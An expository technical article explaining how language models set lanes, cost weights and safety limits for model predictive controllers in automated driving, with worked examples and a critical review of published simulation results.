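# Language models that steer a model predictive controller: how the designs are built and how their safety is tested in simulation

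## Model predictive control and what a language model adds to it

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by repeatedly planning a few seconds ahead. At every control step, often many times a second, a computer predicts how the machine would respond to various commands, finds the sequence predicted to best meet a set objective, sends the first command and discards the rest. Then it measures the machine's new state and plans again. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used MPC since the 1980s, and faster computers later extended its use to cars, drones and legged robots.

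LLM-conditioned MPC combines such a controller with a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to generate text in response to text. While the machine runs, the LLM takes a description of the scene as input and sets part of the planning problem, such as the lane, the importance of speed relative to comfort, or the distance to keep. A vision-language model (VLM) also accepts images, so a camera picture can replace the written description. Most of the published work concerns automated driving, where the controlled vehicle is called the ego vehicle.

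### The planning problem

*Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (Gadgil and Tomar, 2026) describes the components of model predictive control for cars. The state is a list of numbers describing the vehicle at one moment, such as its position, speed and heading. The control input is what the controller can command, usually acceleration and steering angle. A prediction model calculates the next state from the current state and input. For cars, this model is often simple geometry, in which position advances by speed times the length of the time step, and heading turns at a rate that depends on speed, steering angle and wheelbase. This geometry leaves out tyre slip and suspension, so the predictions become inaccurate on ice or in a violent swerve. The horizon is the number of steps, N, that the plan covers.

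The cost is a single number that grades a candidate plan, lower being better. For one state x and one input u it has the form

J = Σ [ q · (x_k − x_ref,k)² + r · u_k² ]

summed over the steps k of the horizon. Here x_ref is the target value, and q and r are the cost weights. A large q buys close tracking of the target at the price of harsher commands, and a large r does the reverse. Only the ratio matters in this formula, since doubling both weights leaves the best plan where it was.

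The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines a hard constraint as one that every accepted solution must satisfy. A soft constraint can be violated, but the cost function penalises the violation, which is measured by an extra "slack" variable. An optimisation problem is feasible if at least one plan meets all the hard constraints. Designers soften constraints so that the solver can always return a plan. For example, *AutoMPC* (2025), a code generator for driving controllers, penalises leaving the permitted strip of road and recommends a penalty large enough to outweigh the other terms in the cost function. The textbook recommends keeping physical actuator limits hard and warns that softening a collision constraint changes what a "feasible" plan means.

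### Three seconds behind a slower car

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 20 m behind a car moving at a steady 15 m/s. The controller plans three seconds ahead and chooses one acceleration for each second. The target speed is 20 m/s. For each second, the cost adds a speed weight times the squared difference between the vehicle's speed and the target at the end of that second, plus an effort weight times the squared acceleration. The only hard constraint is that the gap must be at least 10 m at the end of each second.

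Holding 20 m/s costs nothing, because the car is already at its target and uses no effort. But the gap then shrinks by 5 m every second and ends at 5 m, so the constraint excludes that plan. The optimiser has to find the missing 5 m by braking, and early braking finds more of it than late braking. Each 1 m/s² of braking adds 2.5 m to the final gap if it comes in the first second, 1.5 m in the second and 0.5 m in the third. Writing b₁, b₂ and b₃ for the braking in the three seconds, the constraint on the final gap becomes

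2.5·b₁ + 1.5·b₂ + 0.5·b₃ ≥ 5

and the weights determine how the three seconds share the work.

| Plan | Braking in each second (m/s²) | Speed after each second (m/s) | Gap after each second (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed (excluded) | 0, 0, 0 | 20, 20, 20 | 15, 10, 5 |
| Effort weight 10, speed weight 1 | 1.49, 0.79, 0.18 | 18.5, 17.7, 17.5 | 15.7, 12.6, 10.0 |
| Effort weight 1, speed weight 10 | 2.13, 0.10, −0.97 | 17.9, 17.8, 18.7 | 16.1, 13.3, 10.0 |

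With a heavy effort weight, the car brakes gently and then eases off. With the weights swapped, it brakes hard, nearly holds its speed for a second, and then accelerates back towards 20 m/s. The final gap is 10 m in both cases, but a passenger would feel the difference. Setting weights by intuition can have unintended effects, since someone who raised the speed weight to make the car drive more assertively would get sharper braking in the first second.

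If the distance constraint is soft, with a penalty of 10 times the squared shortfall in metres, the effort-heavy weights give a final gap of 9.3 m and the speed-heavy weights give 8.4 m. Whoever sets the weights therefore also sets the safety distance, perhaps without noticing.

Hard constraints can make the problem infeasible. If another car cuts in 12 m ahead, also at 15 m/s, and the road allows braking of at most 5 m/s², the gap after one second is 9.5 m at best, so no plan meets the limit. The controller then needs a fallback, which is a fixed safe action such as braking in lane.

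Replanning corrects much of what a short plan misses. After one second of the gentle plan, the gap is 15.7 m and the speed is 18.5 m/s. Replanning at this point raises the next braking step from 0.79 m/s² to 1.45 m/s². The old plan ended when the gap reached 10 m, with the ego vehicle still 2.5 m/s faster than the car ahead. Its cost did not include the following second, which the new plan covers because its horizon has moved forward. A separate question is whether an admissible plan will always exist at the next step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), another textbook, calls this persistent feasibility and lists it with stability as a key concern in MPC.

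Even a feasible plan is feasible only for the predicted motion. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, it guarantees nothing between the sampled instants, or when there is model error, estimation error or delay. If the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s² during the first second of the example, then at the end of that second the gap is 1.5 m shorter than planned and the closing speed is 3 m/s higher.

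### Planning by random samples

Some of the driving designs use model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which replaces the exact solver with sampling. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Williams, Drews and colleagues, 2017) describes the method for fast driving on a dirt track. The controller adds random noise to its previous plan to make many variants, predicts the trajectory of each and computes its cost S. Each variant receives a weight proportional to exp(−S/λ), where λ is a tuning constant, and the new plan is the weighted average. With λ = 1, three variants with costs of 1, 2 and 5 receive about 72%, 27% and 1% of the weight. The method needs no derivatives, so the cost can jump abruptly, for instance at the edge of the track. Williams and colleagues ran it 40 times a second on a graphics processor and drove a 1:5 scale vehicle for more than 100 km. By the time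 of *BC-MPPI* (2025), implementations could evaluate thousands of trajectories in under a millisecond. In basic MPPI, a forbidden region is only a region of very high cost, so the limit is a soft constraint however steep the penalty. *BC-MPPI* adds a separate layer for constraints. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) instead puts a very large penalty on trajectories whose collision probability exceeds 5%, and its language model cannot change that penalty.

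### Why people want a language model here

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues note that engineers usually tune the cost weights offline and then leave them fixed. Weights that suit an empty motorway may work badly at a crowded junction, and *LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023) calls a single set of weights for all driving impractical. Fixed safety limits have the same problem. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits conservative enough for ice severely restrict a car on dry asphalt, while limits tuned for asphalt are unsafe on ice.

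Control engineers have long had ways to adapt MPC while it runs that don't require a language model. Gadgil and Tomar review controllers that switch between precomputed settings according to speed, retune their own weights, or lengthen and shorten the horizon. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a small neural network, rather than a language model, to pick among several MPC versions, because the most elaborate version needs over 20 times the computation of a simpler one.

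The argument for adding a language model is that it might handle situations the designers did not anticipate. Driving involves many rare situations, and Sha and colleagues cite an earlier learned system for which 30 million recorded examples were still too few. A language model's general knowledge might fill some of the gap. For example, it could infer that a car stopped in a junction with its wheels turned is probably waiting to turn left, or that a white road ahead is probably slippery. Inferring slipperiness in advance is useful because methods that estimate grip from tyre behaviour can only judge the surface already under the tyres. A language model also lets passengers state wishes in ordinary words. One example from Martinez-Baselga and colleagues is "I am feeling dizzy", which a speed sensor cannot detect.

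It is unclear how much the published designs use this general knowledge. The VLM of Yang and colleagues chooses among three road surfaces, three kinds of weather, day or night, and three levels of lighting, for 54 combinations, and the labels come from the conditions used in the simulator. A purpose-built image classifier might well do that job. The best reason to use a language model is to handle rare scenes, which tests are least likely to include.

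### Why the model does not get the steering wheel

A language model could in principle output steering and acceleration commands directly. Vision-language-action models do something close to this by turning camera input into trajectories or commands, and they are now an active research area. In LLM-conditioned MPC, the controller computes the steering and acceleration instead, for three reasons.

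The most obvious objection is speed. A call to a large model can take seconds, and a car at 20 m/s travels 40 m in two seconds. Another objection is precision. Sha and colleagues found language models insufficiently sensitive to exact numbers, so they had theirs choose an interval, and the controller used the midpoint. Yang and colleagues ask for labels such as "wet" or "snow" for the same reason. The precision objection is the most likely to weaken as models improve. LanguageMPC ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, although a model small enough to run in a car will be less capable than the best ones.

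The remaining reason is that a language model has no dynamics model of the particular machine. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, observe that motor commands depend on the hardware and seldom appear in training text. Hardly anyone who writes "stand up" also writes down the torque for the hip motor. An MPC, by contrast, contains an explicit model of the machine and its limits, and engineers have decades of theory for analysing it. Du and Chan (2026), in the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, keep the language model out of the fast loop because of what existing theory can prove, but they do not claim that it could never belong there.

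### How the idea took shape in 2023

The compromise came from robotics. In June 2023, Yu and colleagues at Google DeepMind had GPT-4 set the weights and targets of a reward function, which is a cost with its sign reversed, and used an MPC to compute the joint movements. Across 17 simulated tasks for a four-legged robot and a robot hand, the system reliably handled 90%, against 50% for a baseline in which the language model called ready-made motion skills. This result supports having the language model write costs rather than call ready-made skills, but the comparison did not include a language model that issued motor commands directly.

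*ChatMPC* (Miyaoka, Inoue and Nii, September 2023) let a user adjust a simulated cleaning robot by chat. A small language model sorted each sentence into one of four classes, and the class determined whether a number in the safety constraint was doubled or halved. When the user wrote "Separate from the vase", the robot kept further away from it.

LanguageMPC applied the approach to driving in October 2023. Like Google DeepMind's, its cost function is a weighted sum of deviations from targets. In December, Wang, Jiao and colleagues, mostly at Northwestern University, published *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (2023), which describes a highway design called LLM-conditioned MPC, in which GPT-4 picks the lane. They objected that LanguageMPC ignored uncertainty in predicting other traffic and included no safety analysis.

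### Two layers running at different speeds

Nearly all these systems have a slow layer that interprets the scene and a fast layer that moves the vehicle. In the example, a program uses a template to turn sensor data into text such as "a slower car is 20 m ahead in your lane; time to collision 4 seconds". Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present motion, here 20 m divided by 5 m/s. Designs with a VLM can send the camera image instead. The language model receives the text or image with standing instructions and replies in a prescribed format.

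A conventional software parser then reads the reply. In Yang and colleagues' design, the reply must contain four fields, each with a label from a permitted list. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) gives every adjustable parameter a name, a valid range and a default value. The parser, or a fixed lookup table applied after it, converts the reply into numbers for the controller. The parser can detect a malformed reply or an out-of-range number, but not a well-formed reply that is wrong about the road.

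The controller uses those numbers to solve its planning problem and sends the first command to the vehicle, and sensors report the new state. This fast loop repeats many times before the language model's next answer arrives. Yang and colleagues run the VLM every 2 seconds and the controller at 20 steps a second, so each answer applies to about forty control steps. The slow loop is complete when the language model receives a new description of the scene. In some designs, the controller also reports whether the last choice was feasible.

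Miyaoka and colleagues have a compact notation for this. Call the adjustable numbers θ. The controller then solves

minimise J_θ(X, U), subject to X ∈ 𝒳_θ and U ∈ 𝒰_θ

where X is the predicted sequence of states, U the sequence of inputs, and 𝒳_θ and 𝒰_θ the sets that the constraints allow. The language model never produces U. It changes θ, and designs differ in which part of the problem θ reaches.

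### Four things the model may set

One option is for the language model to choose the manoeuvre, such as keeping the lane, changing left or waiting at the junction. Wang and colleagues take this approach. If the language model in the example chooses an empty left lane, the distance constraint no longer applies to the slower car once the ego vehicle has moved over, so the controller can hold 20 m/s. The controller still has to find a path into that lane, and one may not exist.

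The language model may instead set weights and targets, as in LanguageMPC and the design of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues. As the table above shows, a poor choice of weights can make the ride jerky or slow, but it cannot produce a plan with a gap under 10 m as long as the distance constraint is hard. If safety is only another term in the cost function, poor weights can also allow a smaller gap.

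Letting the language model set the safety limits themselves, as Yang and colleagues do, makes caution in snow possible, but it also means the model can set them wrongly. If the model lowers the limit in the example from 10 m to 5 m, the plan that holds 20 m/s satisfies the constraint exactly and has zero cost, so the controller plans no braking.

Finally, the language model may choose the optimisation problem. It could pick from a list of prepared problems, as a small neural network does in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, and engineers can test each problem on the list beforehand. In *NARRATE* (Ismail, Arbues and colleagues, 2024), a language model instead writes the objective and constraints for a robot's task as mathematical expressions, which an MPC then solves. This lets the robot take on tasks that nobody formulated in advance. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025)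 argues that the current limitations of language models hold such methods back, and learns the objective and constraints from human demonstrations instead. Letting a language model write the constraints is also a safety risk, because if it omits an obstacle, the controller has no other constraint to keep the robot away from it, unless an engineer has added one that the model cannot edit.

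## Letting the language model choose the lane or manoeuvre

On a three-lane road, a language model that picks the lane has three options, and its choice determines which cars the plan has to avoid. Wang and colleagues print their planning problem with and without GPT-4's answer, which shows what the answer changes. They tested the design in 2023 on a one-way, three-lane road in HighwayEnv, an open-source simulator of simple motorway traffic.

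### From traffic to a target lane

GPT-4 receives template sentences about each car within a set range. They give the car's lane, whether it is ahead or behind and faster or slower than the ego vehicle, the time to collision, and the car's predicted intention. GPT-4 replies with a target lane and its reasons. The controller uses only the lane, and it plans and acts for five control steps before GPT-4 chooses again.

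A separate module predicts an interval for each surrounding car's future position instead of a single point, such as 40 to 60 m along the road at some future step. Wang and colleagues assume the true position always lies inside the interval, and every safety claim for the design depends on that assumption.

### The planning problem with and without the answer

Write x for position along the road, y for position across it, s for the full state and u for the commands. If the controller has to find the lane itself, its problem is to

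minimise −x_{t+k} + Σ ‖u_{i+1} − u_i‖

subject to these constraints at every step i from t to t+k:

- s_{i+1} = f(s_i, u_i)
- y_inf ≤ y_i ≤ y_sup
- |x_i − lo_i^j| − L ≥ 0 and |x_i − hi_i^j| − L ≥ 0, for every car j with Lane(j) = Lane(y_i)

The cost function rewards distance covered by the end of the horizon and penalises abrupt changes in the control commands. The constraints keep the plan consistent with the vehicle's dynamics, between the road edges, and clear of other cars. Here lo and hi are the two ends of car j's predicted interval, and L is the safety margin. Lane converts a position across the road into 0, 1 or 2 for the left, middle or right lane.

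The condition on the last line makes the problem difficult. The ego vehicle's lane determines which cars the plan must avoid, but that lane depends on the plan the solver has not yet found. Ordinary solvers improve a plan by small adjustments, but the lane number jumps when the vehicle crosses a marking, and one set of constraints replaces another. The problem is therefore a mixed-integer nonlinear programme, in which some unknowns are whole numbers and some relationships are curved. Over ten steps, three lanes allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lane sequences. Most are physically unrealistic, and good solvers discard many at once, but the search can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

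The LLM-conditioned version keeps the cost, the dynamics and the road edges. It replaces the last line with two constraints:

- Lane(y_i) = Lane(LLM)
- |x_i − lo_i^j| − L ≥ 0 and |x_i − hi_i^j| − L ≥ 0, for every car j with Lane(j) = Lane(LLM)

GPT-4 chooses the lane before the solver starts, so Lane(LLM) is a constant and the solver no longer has to find a lane number. The list of cars to avoid is also fixed by then.

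Wang and colleagues describe fixing the lane to GPT-4's choice as relaxing the constraints, and they report that the problem was often infeasible when the lane was left free. Judging by the formulas, though, fixing the lane makes the search easier without making any new plan available. Any plan that satisfies the fixed-lane constraints also satisfies the free-lane ones, since it stays in one lane and avoids every car there. If a solver reported the free-lane problem infeasible and then found a plan in GPT-4's lane, it had missed a plan that existed. Fixing the lane also excludes every plan in the other lanes, which may include the best one.

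Even with the lane fixed, the ego vehicle must be either ahead of or behind another car in that lane, a discrete choice that the absolute values in the safety constraint leave implicit. If the ego vehicle is already in the lane, its current position usually determines the choice. If it is moving into a lane with several cars, each gap is a separate option, and GPT-4 chooses only the lane. *A Long-Short-Term Mixed-Integer Formulation for Highway Lane Change Planning* (2024) assigns a binary variable to each gap in every other lane and one more to staying in the current lane.

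### What the printed constraints let through

Taken literally, the published formulas for the fixed-lane constraints allow some dangerous plans and rule out some harmless ones. The code used in the experiments may differ from these formulas.

If the margin L is 5 m and another car's predicted interval runs from 40 to 60 m, an ego vehicle planned at 50 m passes both tests because it is 10 m from each end, even though the other car may be at exactly 50 m. The formulas allow any position up to 35 m, from 45 to 55 m, and from 65 m onwards. The middle range exists whenever the interval is at least twice the margin, so it tends to appear late in the horizon, where predictions are least certain. A plan that starts behind the car would have to cross the forbidden band from 35 to 45 m to reach the middle range, and a controller that checks positions ten times a second would normally catch it there.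 A vehicle already alongside the other car has no band to cross, so the flaw is most serious when the predicted intervals are wide from the first step.

The repair is to require a position of at most 35 m or at least 65 m. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*, show the standard way to write such an "or" for a solver. Applied to this interval, a variable γ is 1 for staying behind and 0 for being ahead, and M is a large number such as 1,000:

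x ≤ 35 + M(1 − γ) and x ≥ 65 − Mγ

With γ = 1, the left-hand condition is the real limit and the right-hand one only requires x to exceed −935. With γ = 0, the roles swap. This method adds another whole-number variable for each car and step, which fixing the lane was supposed to avoid. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) avoids the pocket differently, by forbidding every state in which the ego vehicle would overlap any part of the area another car is predicted to occupy.

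The lane equality is also a problem because it applies at every step from the present step, t, onwards. If the ego vehicle is in the middle lane and GPT-4 outputs "left", the constraint requires the vehicle to be in the left lane already. No command can achieve that, so every lane change would be infeasible. The simulated cars did change lanes, so the code presumably imposes the equality only later in the horizon or treats the lane as a target.

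As printed, the safety constraint covers only cars in the lane GPT-4 has chosen. While a vehicle is still leaving its old lane, no constraint keeps it away from the car in front. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s, 20 m behind a car doing 15 m/s. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² to gain distance, which the cost function rewards, it closes the gap in about 2.6 seconds. It must leave the old lane before then, but no constraint ensures that it does. It is also unclear what Lane returns when a neighbour's predicted interval straddles a lane marking, as it may if that neighbour is changing lanes too.

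*LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (Atsuta, Honda and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum straight-line distance between the car and up to six nearby vehicles in any lane, so the limit also covers vehicles in the lane the car is leaving.

### Could the optimiser choose the lane after all?

The case for using a language model to spare the solver a hard search depends on how hard the search is. *Real-time Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming for Vehicle Decision Making and Motion Planning* (2023) describes an optimiser that chooses the lane and the timing of the change itself, and runs fast enough for embedded automotive computers. It achieves this speed with a simplified, linear vehicle model and a purpose-built solver. In tests with small-scale vehicles, a nonlinear MPC then followed the chosen motion, so both layers of the design were optimisers.

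The search becomes much harder when the controller also considers how other drivers might react. Zhu and colleagues plan over a branching tree of possible reactions on a three-lane motorway, with up to five other vehicles in each optimisation. This gives 819 integer variables, and a full solve takes between 0.4 and 3 seconds. To shorten this, they trained a graph neural network to predict the values of the integer variables from the structure of the optimisation problem. When the network is at least 95% confident in a value, the program fixes it, and the solver works out the rest. The program fixed 76.3% of the variables, and 99.95% of those it fixed in the test set matched the optimum. Solving became 2.5 times faster on average, but at 0.3 to 0.65 seconds it still took longer than the 0.2-second control step.

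This network looks like a better way to shrink the search than a call to GPT-4. It needs only a few milliseconds and leaves doubtful cases open, whereas GPT-4's choice of lane is binding until GPT-4 changes it. Lane changes may also be the wrong decisions to fix early. In the three traffic scenes Zhu and colleagues illustrate, the network's confidence was never high enough to fix the lane change, although it was high enough to fix the ego vehicle's position relative to other cars. They also object to separating decisions from motion planning at all, because information gets lost between the layers, decisions arrive late, and the resulting trajectories may not carry them out.

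Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Drive Like a Human*, illustrate the other argument for using a language model, which is its general knowledge. They gave GPT-3.5 written descriptions of two photographs of a pickup truck carrying traffic cones. When all the cones were on the truck, GPT-3.5 answered that there was no need to slow down. When some were also scattered on the road, it advised slowing down and keeping a distance. They add that an optimiser ignores whatever its objective leaves out, and may change lanes pointlessly on an empty road. A small penalty on lane changes would fix that fault, but nobody can write a penalty for every odd object on a road. The motorway design of Wang and colleagues gives GPT-4 little chance to use such knowledge, because its template has nowhere to describe a traffic cone.

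### Changing lanes in stages

The motorway design treats each lane choice as a separate decision. Wang and colleagues also built a design in which GPT-4 takes the vehicle through a lane change in stages. It uses a state machine, which is a list of permitted states and the moves allowed between them. The three states are "stay", "attempt" and "finish". In "attempt", the vehicle moves to the boundary between the two lanes and the system monitors how the car behind in the target lane responds.

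To judge that response, GPT-4 classifies each surrounding vehicle as cooperative or aggressive from its times to collision over the past three steps, using a few human-labelled examples in the instructions as a guide. Before moving to another state, GPT-4 checks that the state machine permits the move, that the time to collision is above a threshold, and that the surrounding vehicles seem cooperative. A separate reflection module then enforces the state rules and the minimum safety requirement, and reports any breach to GPT-4 for the next attempt. The module does not check the judgement of intentions, so it does not catch a vehicle wrongly classified as cooperative. The MPC still has to find a feasible trajectory.

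In the worked example, the ego vehicle is in the middle lane and its goal is to move left, but the gap is too small. GPT-4 chooses "stay" while the ego vehicle accelerates past one of the cars in the left lane. GPT-4 then chooses "attempt", classifies the car now behind as cooperative, and chooses "finish".

A controller can also test other drivers' intentions without a language model. Zhu and colleagues built one that estimates the probability that each driver is cautious or aggressive, and updates it by Bayes' rule from the driver's observed acceleration. If a given level of braking is four times as likely from a cautious driver as from an aggressive one, observing it raises the probability of caution from 50% to 80%. The optimiser includes these future updates in its plan, so it can choose a small provocation when the driver's reaction would be informative enough to justify it. In one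 simulated motorway merge, the ego vehicle sped up 0.8 seconds into the episode, the other driver yielded, and the ego vehicle merged ahead. The simulated drivers followed the same two-type model that the controller used to interpret them, which made the inference easier than it would be on a road.

### The 2023 results

Wang and colleagues compared both designs with DriveLikeAHuman, a system built by Fu and colleagues. In the original system, GPT-3.5 calls software tools that list the available actions and check each one for safety, then chooses to speed up, slow down, hold speed or change lane. Fu and colleagues reported that the system completed over 60% of its HighwayEnv runs without any driving-specific training. Wang and colleagues added their own prediction intervals to the system and adapted its safety rule to match.

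The motorway experiment ran each method for five episodes of 300 control steps, with a top speed of 40 m/s. The LLM-conditioned MPC had no collisions in 1,500 steps and more than 300 lane decisions. DriveLikeAHuman crashed in four of its five episodes, at around the 30th to 50th step, and a failed call to the language model affected the other. Mean speeds were 34.3 m/s for the MPC design and 31.9 m/s for DriveLikeAHuman. The difference is hard to interpret because DriveLikeAHuman's average presumably comes largely from the short stretches before its crashes, and the MPC's cost function rewards distance.

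The reported latency was 1.7 seconds for the MPC design and 55.5 seconds for DriveLikeAHuman, which calls its language model at every control step and reasons at length each time. The 1.7 seconds is an average over steps with and without a call to GPT-4. Its standard deviation is 2.7 seconds, which would fit about 7 seconds for the step with a call and a third of a second for each of the four steps without one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither system is fast enough for a real car.

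The staged design faced a lane-changing test, which the published table describes as 17 episodes.

| Method | Collision rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Staged design | 0% | 100% |
| DriveLikeAHuman | 47.1% | 41.2% |
| Staged design without the braking fallback | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| Staged design without the reflection module | 0% | 92.3% |

DriveLikeAHuman's percentages correspond to eight collisions and seven successful lane changes in 17 episodes. The last two rows match 13 episodes, with three collisions in the version without the fallback and one unsuccessful lane change in the version without reflection. They cannot come from 17 episodes, because no whole number out of 17 gives 23.1% or 92.3%. If so, the braking fallback prevented several crashes, but the evidence for the reflection module comes from a single episode. Samples of 5, 13 or 17 episodes are too small to establish a low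 collision rate.

These results are for the 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may well choose lanes better. The more lasting problem is that the two systems differ in too many ways. DriveLikeAHuman moved the car with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which corrects the difference between a measured value and its target but doesn't plan ahead. Wang and colleagues attribute its motorway crashes to the PID controller and to a safety rule that ignores vehicle dynamics. Much of the gain may therefore come from the MPC. A version with the same MPC and fallback but a simple rule for picking the lane would have shown what GPT-4 contributed.

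### The same language model with different controllers

Atsuta and colleagues came closer to separating the two contributions. They connected GPT-4o to different controllers in HighwayEnv and gave it the same instructions each time, which included a safe distance to keep and mentioned a passenger in a hurry. GPT-4o received text and an overhead image of the traffic, and the simulation paused while it answered. Each version drove for 50 seconds from each of 30 random starting arrangements.

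All 30 episodes ended without a collision with an MPC, compared with only 4 of 30 with a PID controller. GPT-4o's lane choices were almost as good in the PID version, where 91.3% of lane changes kept the required distance from cars in the new lane, against 94.8% with the MPC. The main problem with PID was following distance, as the car often ran into the vehicle ahead.

This supports the suspicion that the controller accounts for most of the safety gain, but some of the gain may come from taking speed decisions away from the language model. In the PID version, GPT-4o also decided once a second whether to speed up or slow down. In the MPC version, a fixed rule chose between holding a constant speed and following the car ahead, and the controller managed the gap.

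The lane choices still mattered. When Atsuta and colleagues removed the safe-distance instruction, the MPC version had two more collisions in 30 episodes, and the share of safe lane changes fell by 20.8 percentage points. A third version, in which the controller could also rework or reject a lane change, still had no collisions, and all its lane changes were safe. All the tests used MPPI, so the distance limits were heavy penalties rather than hard constraints. Every version used a language model, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-4o chose better lanes than a simple rule would have.

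### Larger menus of manoeuvres

More recent designs let the language model give more detailed instructions than a lane name. In *SanDRA*, the model returns a ranked list of action pairs, each combining a speed action with a lane action, such as stopping while staying in lane. Software converts each pair into a formula of temporal logic, which can express that something must always hold or must eventually happen, and adds formal versions of traffic rules. It then calculates which states the vehicle could reach at each step while obeying the formula and avoiding the areas other road users may occupy. If any step has no such state, the software rejects the pair and tries the next one. Otherwise, the trajectory planner can use the set of reachable states as a constraint. If the software rejects every pair, the vehicle follows a fail-safe trajectory.

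Because the language model ranks actions, one call supplies several alternatives. However, when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on recorded human driving, they put the human's action first and filled the lower ranks with other feasible actions at random. A model trained this way learns little about which action is second best. The check uses slightly larger sets that contain the exact reachable sets, which are generally impossible to compute. An empty set therefore proves that an action is impossible, but when the set is not empty the planner still has to find a safe trajectory, and there may not be one. The guarantee also depends on the predictions of other traffic.

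Huang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Adaptive Motion Planning with Distilled Vision-Language Model in Safety-Critical Situations*, let a VLM choose a strategy for a simulated delivery robot, such as yielding, following cautiously, overtaking, edging past or stopping. Each strategy has a prepared template of MPC settings: two cost weights, a penalty for coming too close to obstacles, a minimum distance, a scaling factor for the reference commands and a reference path. The minimum distance is a soft constraint, so the choice of strategy also sets how firmly the controller keeps the robot away from obstacles. A small VLM processes the last three camera frames up to three times a second and calls the larger one only when another road user behaves unusually. The larger model takes 1.7 seconds to answer, during which the MPC continues at 20 Hz with its existing settings. A minimum holding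 time prevents the robot from switching rapidly between strategies.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger VLM on strategies suggested by Gemini 3.0 Flash, a commercial model. They ran each strategy in the CARLA driving simulator and kept only those that caused no collision. On 200 held-out scenes, the fine-tuned model matched the verified label 96% of the time, against 86% for Gemini and 42% for the same model before fine-tuning. These scores may understate how well Gemini and the untuned model did, because a scene can have several safe strategies but only one counts as correct.

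Unlike the motorway experiments, this comparison includes an MPC with no language model. In the hardest of three delivery scenarios, the smallest time to collision averaged 1.77 seconds over 20 trials with the VLM and 1.13 seconds with the plain MPC, and the two finished in almost the same time. Calling a VLM at fixed intervals gave 1.36 seconds, so most of the improvement came with the fine-tuned model and the event trigger. The fine-tuning scenes came from the same simulated town as the delivery scenarios, which may have helped. In the easiest scenario, the smallest time to collision rose from 1.30 to 2.13 seconds with the VLM, but the robot took 32.8 seconds instead of 31.3 over a slightly shorter path, so some of the extra margin may have come from driving more slowly.

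## Letting the language model set cost weights and target values

New weights or targets change only which plan minimizes the cost function, and the controller still has the same cars to avoid. That is fairly harmless when safety is a hard constraint, but LanguageMPC made safety part of the cost function, so the controller can trade it off against every other term.

### How LanguageMPC builds its cost

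Sha and colleagues add three costs together. The tracking cost grows with the squared deviation from a reference path and speed, which a program draws up without regard to traffic lights or other road users. The action cost penalises abrupt changes in acceleration and steering. It also penalises any departure from an acceleration and steering angle that GPT-3.5 has suggested, which they call the action bias. The safety cost is

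C_safety = w · Σ (d_i − d̂_i)²

where d_i is the distance to vehicle i, d̂_i is the desired distance and w is the safety weight. The published problem has no hard distance constraint.

As written, this formula also penalises being too far away. If the desired distance is 20 m, a car 5 m ahead adds 225 to the sum and a car 60 m ahead adds 1,600, so minimising the sum would favour catching up with the distant car. The code presumably counts only shortfalls or leaves out distant vehicles.

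GPT-3.5 shapes this cost in several steps. A program first draws three possible paths for each vehicle, towards the three nearest lanes. GPT-3.5 picks the most likely path for every other vehicle and the best path for the ego vehicle to track. It then marks each vehicle as relevant or irrelevant, and a mask sets the data on irrelevant vehicles to zero. Next, it chooses an interval for acceleration and another for steering, and the midpoints of these intervals become the action bias. Finally, it picks weights for tracking, the action bias, smoothness and safety from a prepared pool.

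The action bias has little effect without a suitable weight. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 15 m/s, and GPT-3.5 chooses the interval from −4 to −2 m/s², so the bias is −3. With a speed weight w_v and an action weight w_s, a controller that plans one second ahead would minimise

w_v · (10 + a − 15)² + w_s · (a + 3)²

With equal weights, the best acceleration is +1 m/s², so the car speeds up although the model advised braking. With w_s ten times as large as w_v, the car brakes at 2.3 m/s². Sha and colleagues describe a left turn in which GPT-3.5 picks a large action weight so that the car stops and waits instead of following its reference path. But a heavily weighted bias is almost a direct command, and a mistaken suggestion to accelerate would get the same large weight.

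The mask is more dangerous, because a wrong mask makes the controller ignore a vehicle. In one published example, the ego vehicle drives straight through a junction while another car waits to turn left. GPT-3.5 infers that the other driver is giving way and masks that car. If the driver then turns anyway, the controller will plan as though the car were not there until GPT-3.5 next answers. If the slower car in the earlier motorway example were masked, holding 20 m/s would carry no penalty even with a collision four seconds away, and nothing else in the published controller would prevent it.

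### The SUMO test

Sha and colleagues tested LanguageMPC in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, on five types of difficult scene, with 25 scenes of each type. They compared it with five baselines. One was the same MPC with fixed weights, which engineers had tuned and tried on a real vehicle. This baseline took every road user in range into account. The other four were planners trained by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards over many simulated drives. These planners output acceleration and steering directly. The table gives the number of scenes, out of 25, that ended in a collision.

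| Scene type | LanguageMPC | Fixed-weight MPC | Four reinforcement-learning planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with signals | 0 | 2 | 6 to 7 |
| Junction without signals | 0 | 2 | 7 to 9 |
| Lane driving | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Roundabout | 0 | 1 | 4 to 6 |
| Emergency obstacle avoidance | 3 | 8 | 7 to 11 |

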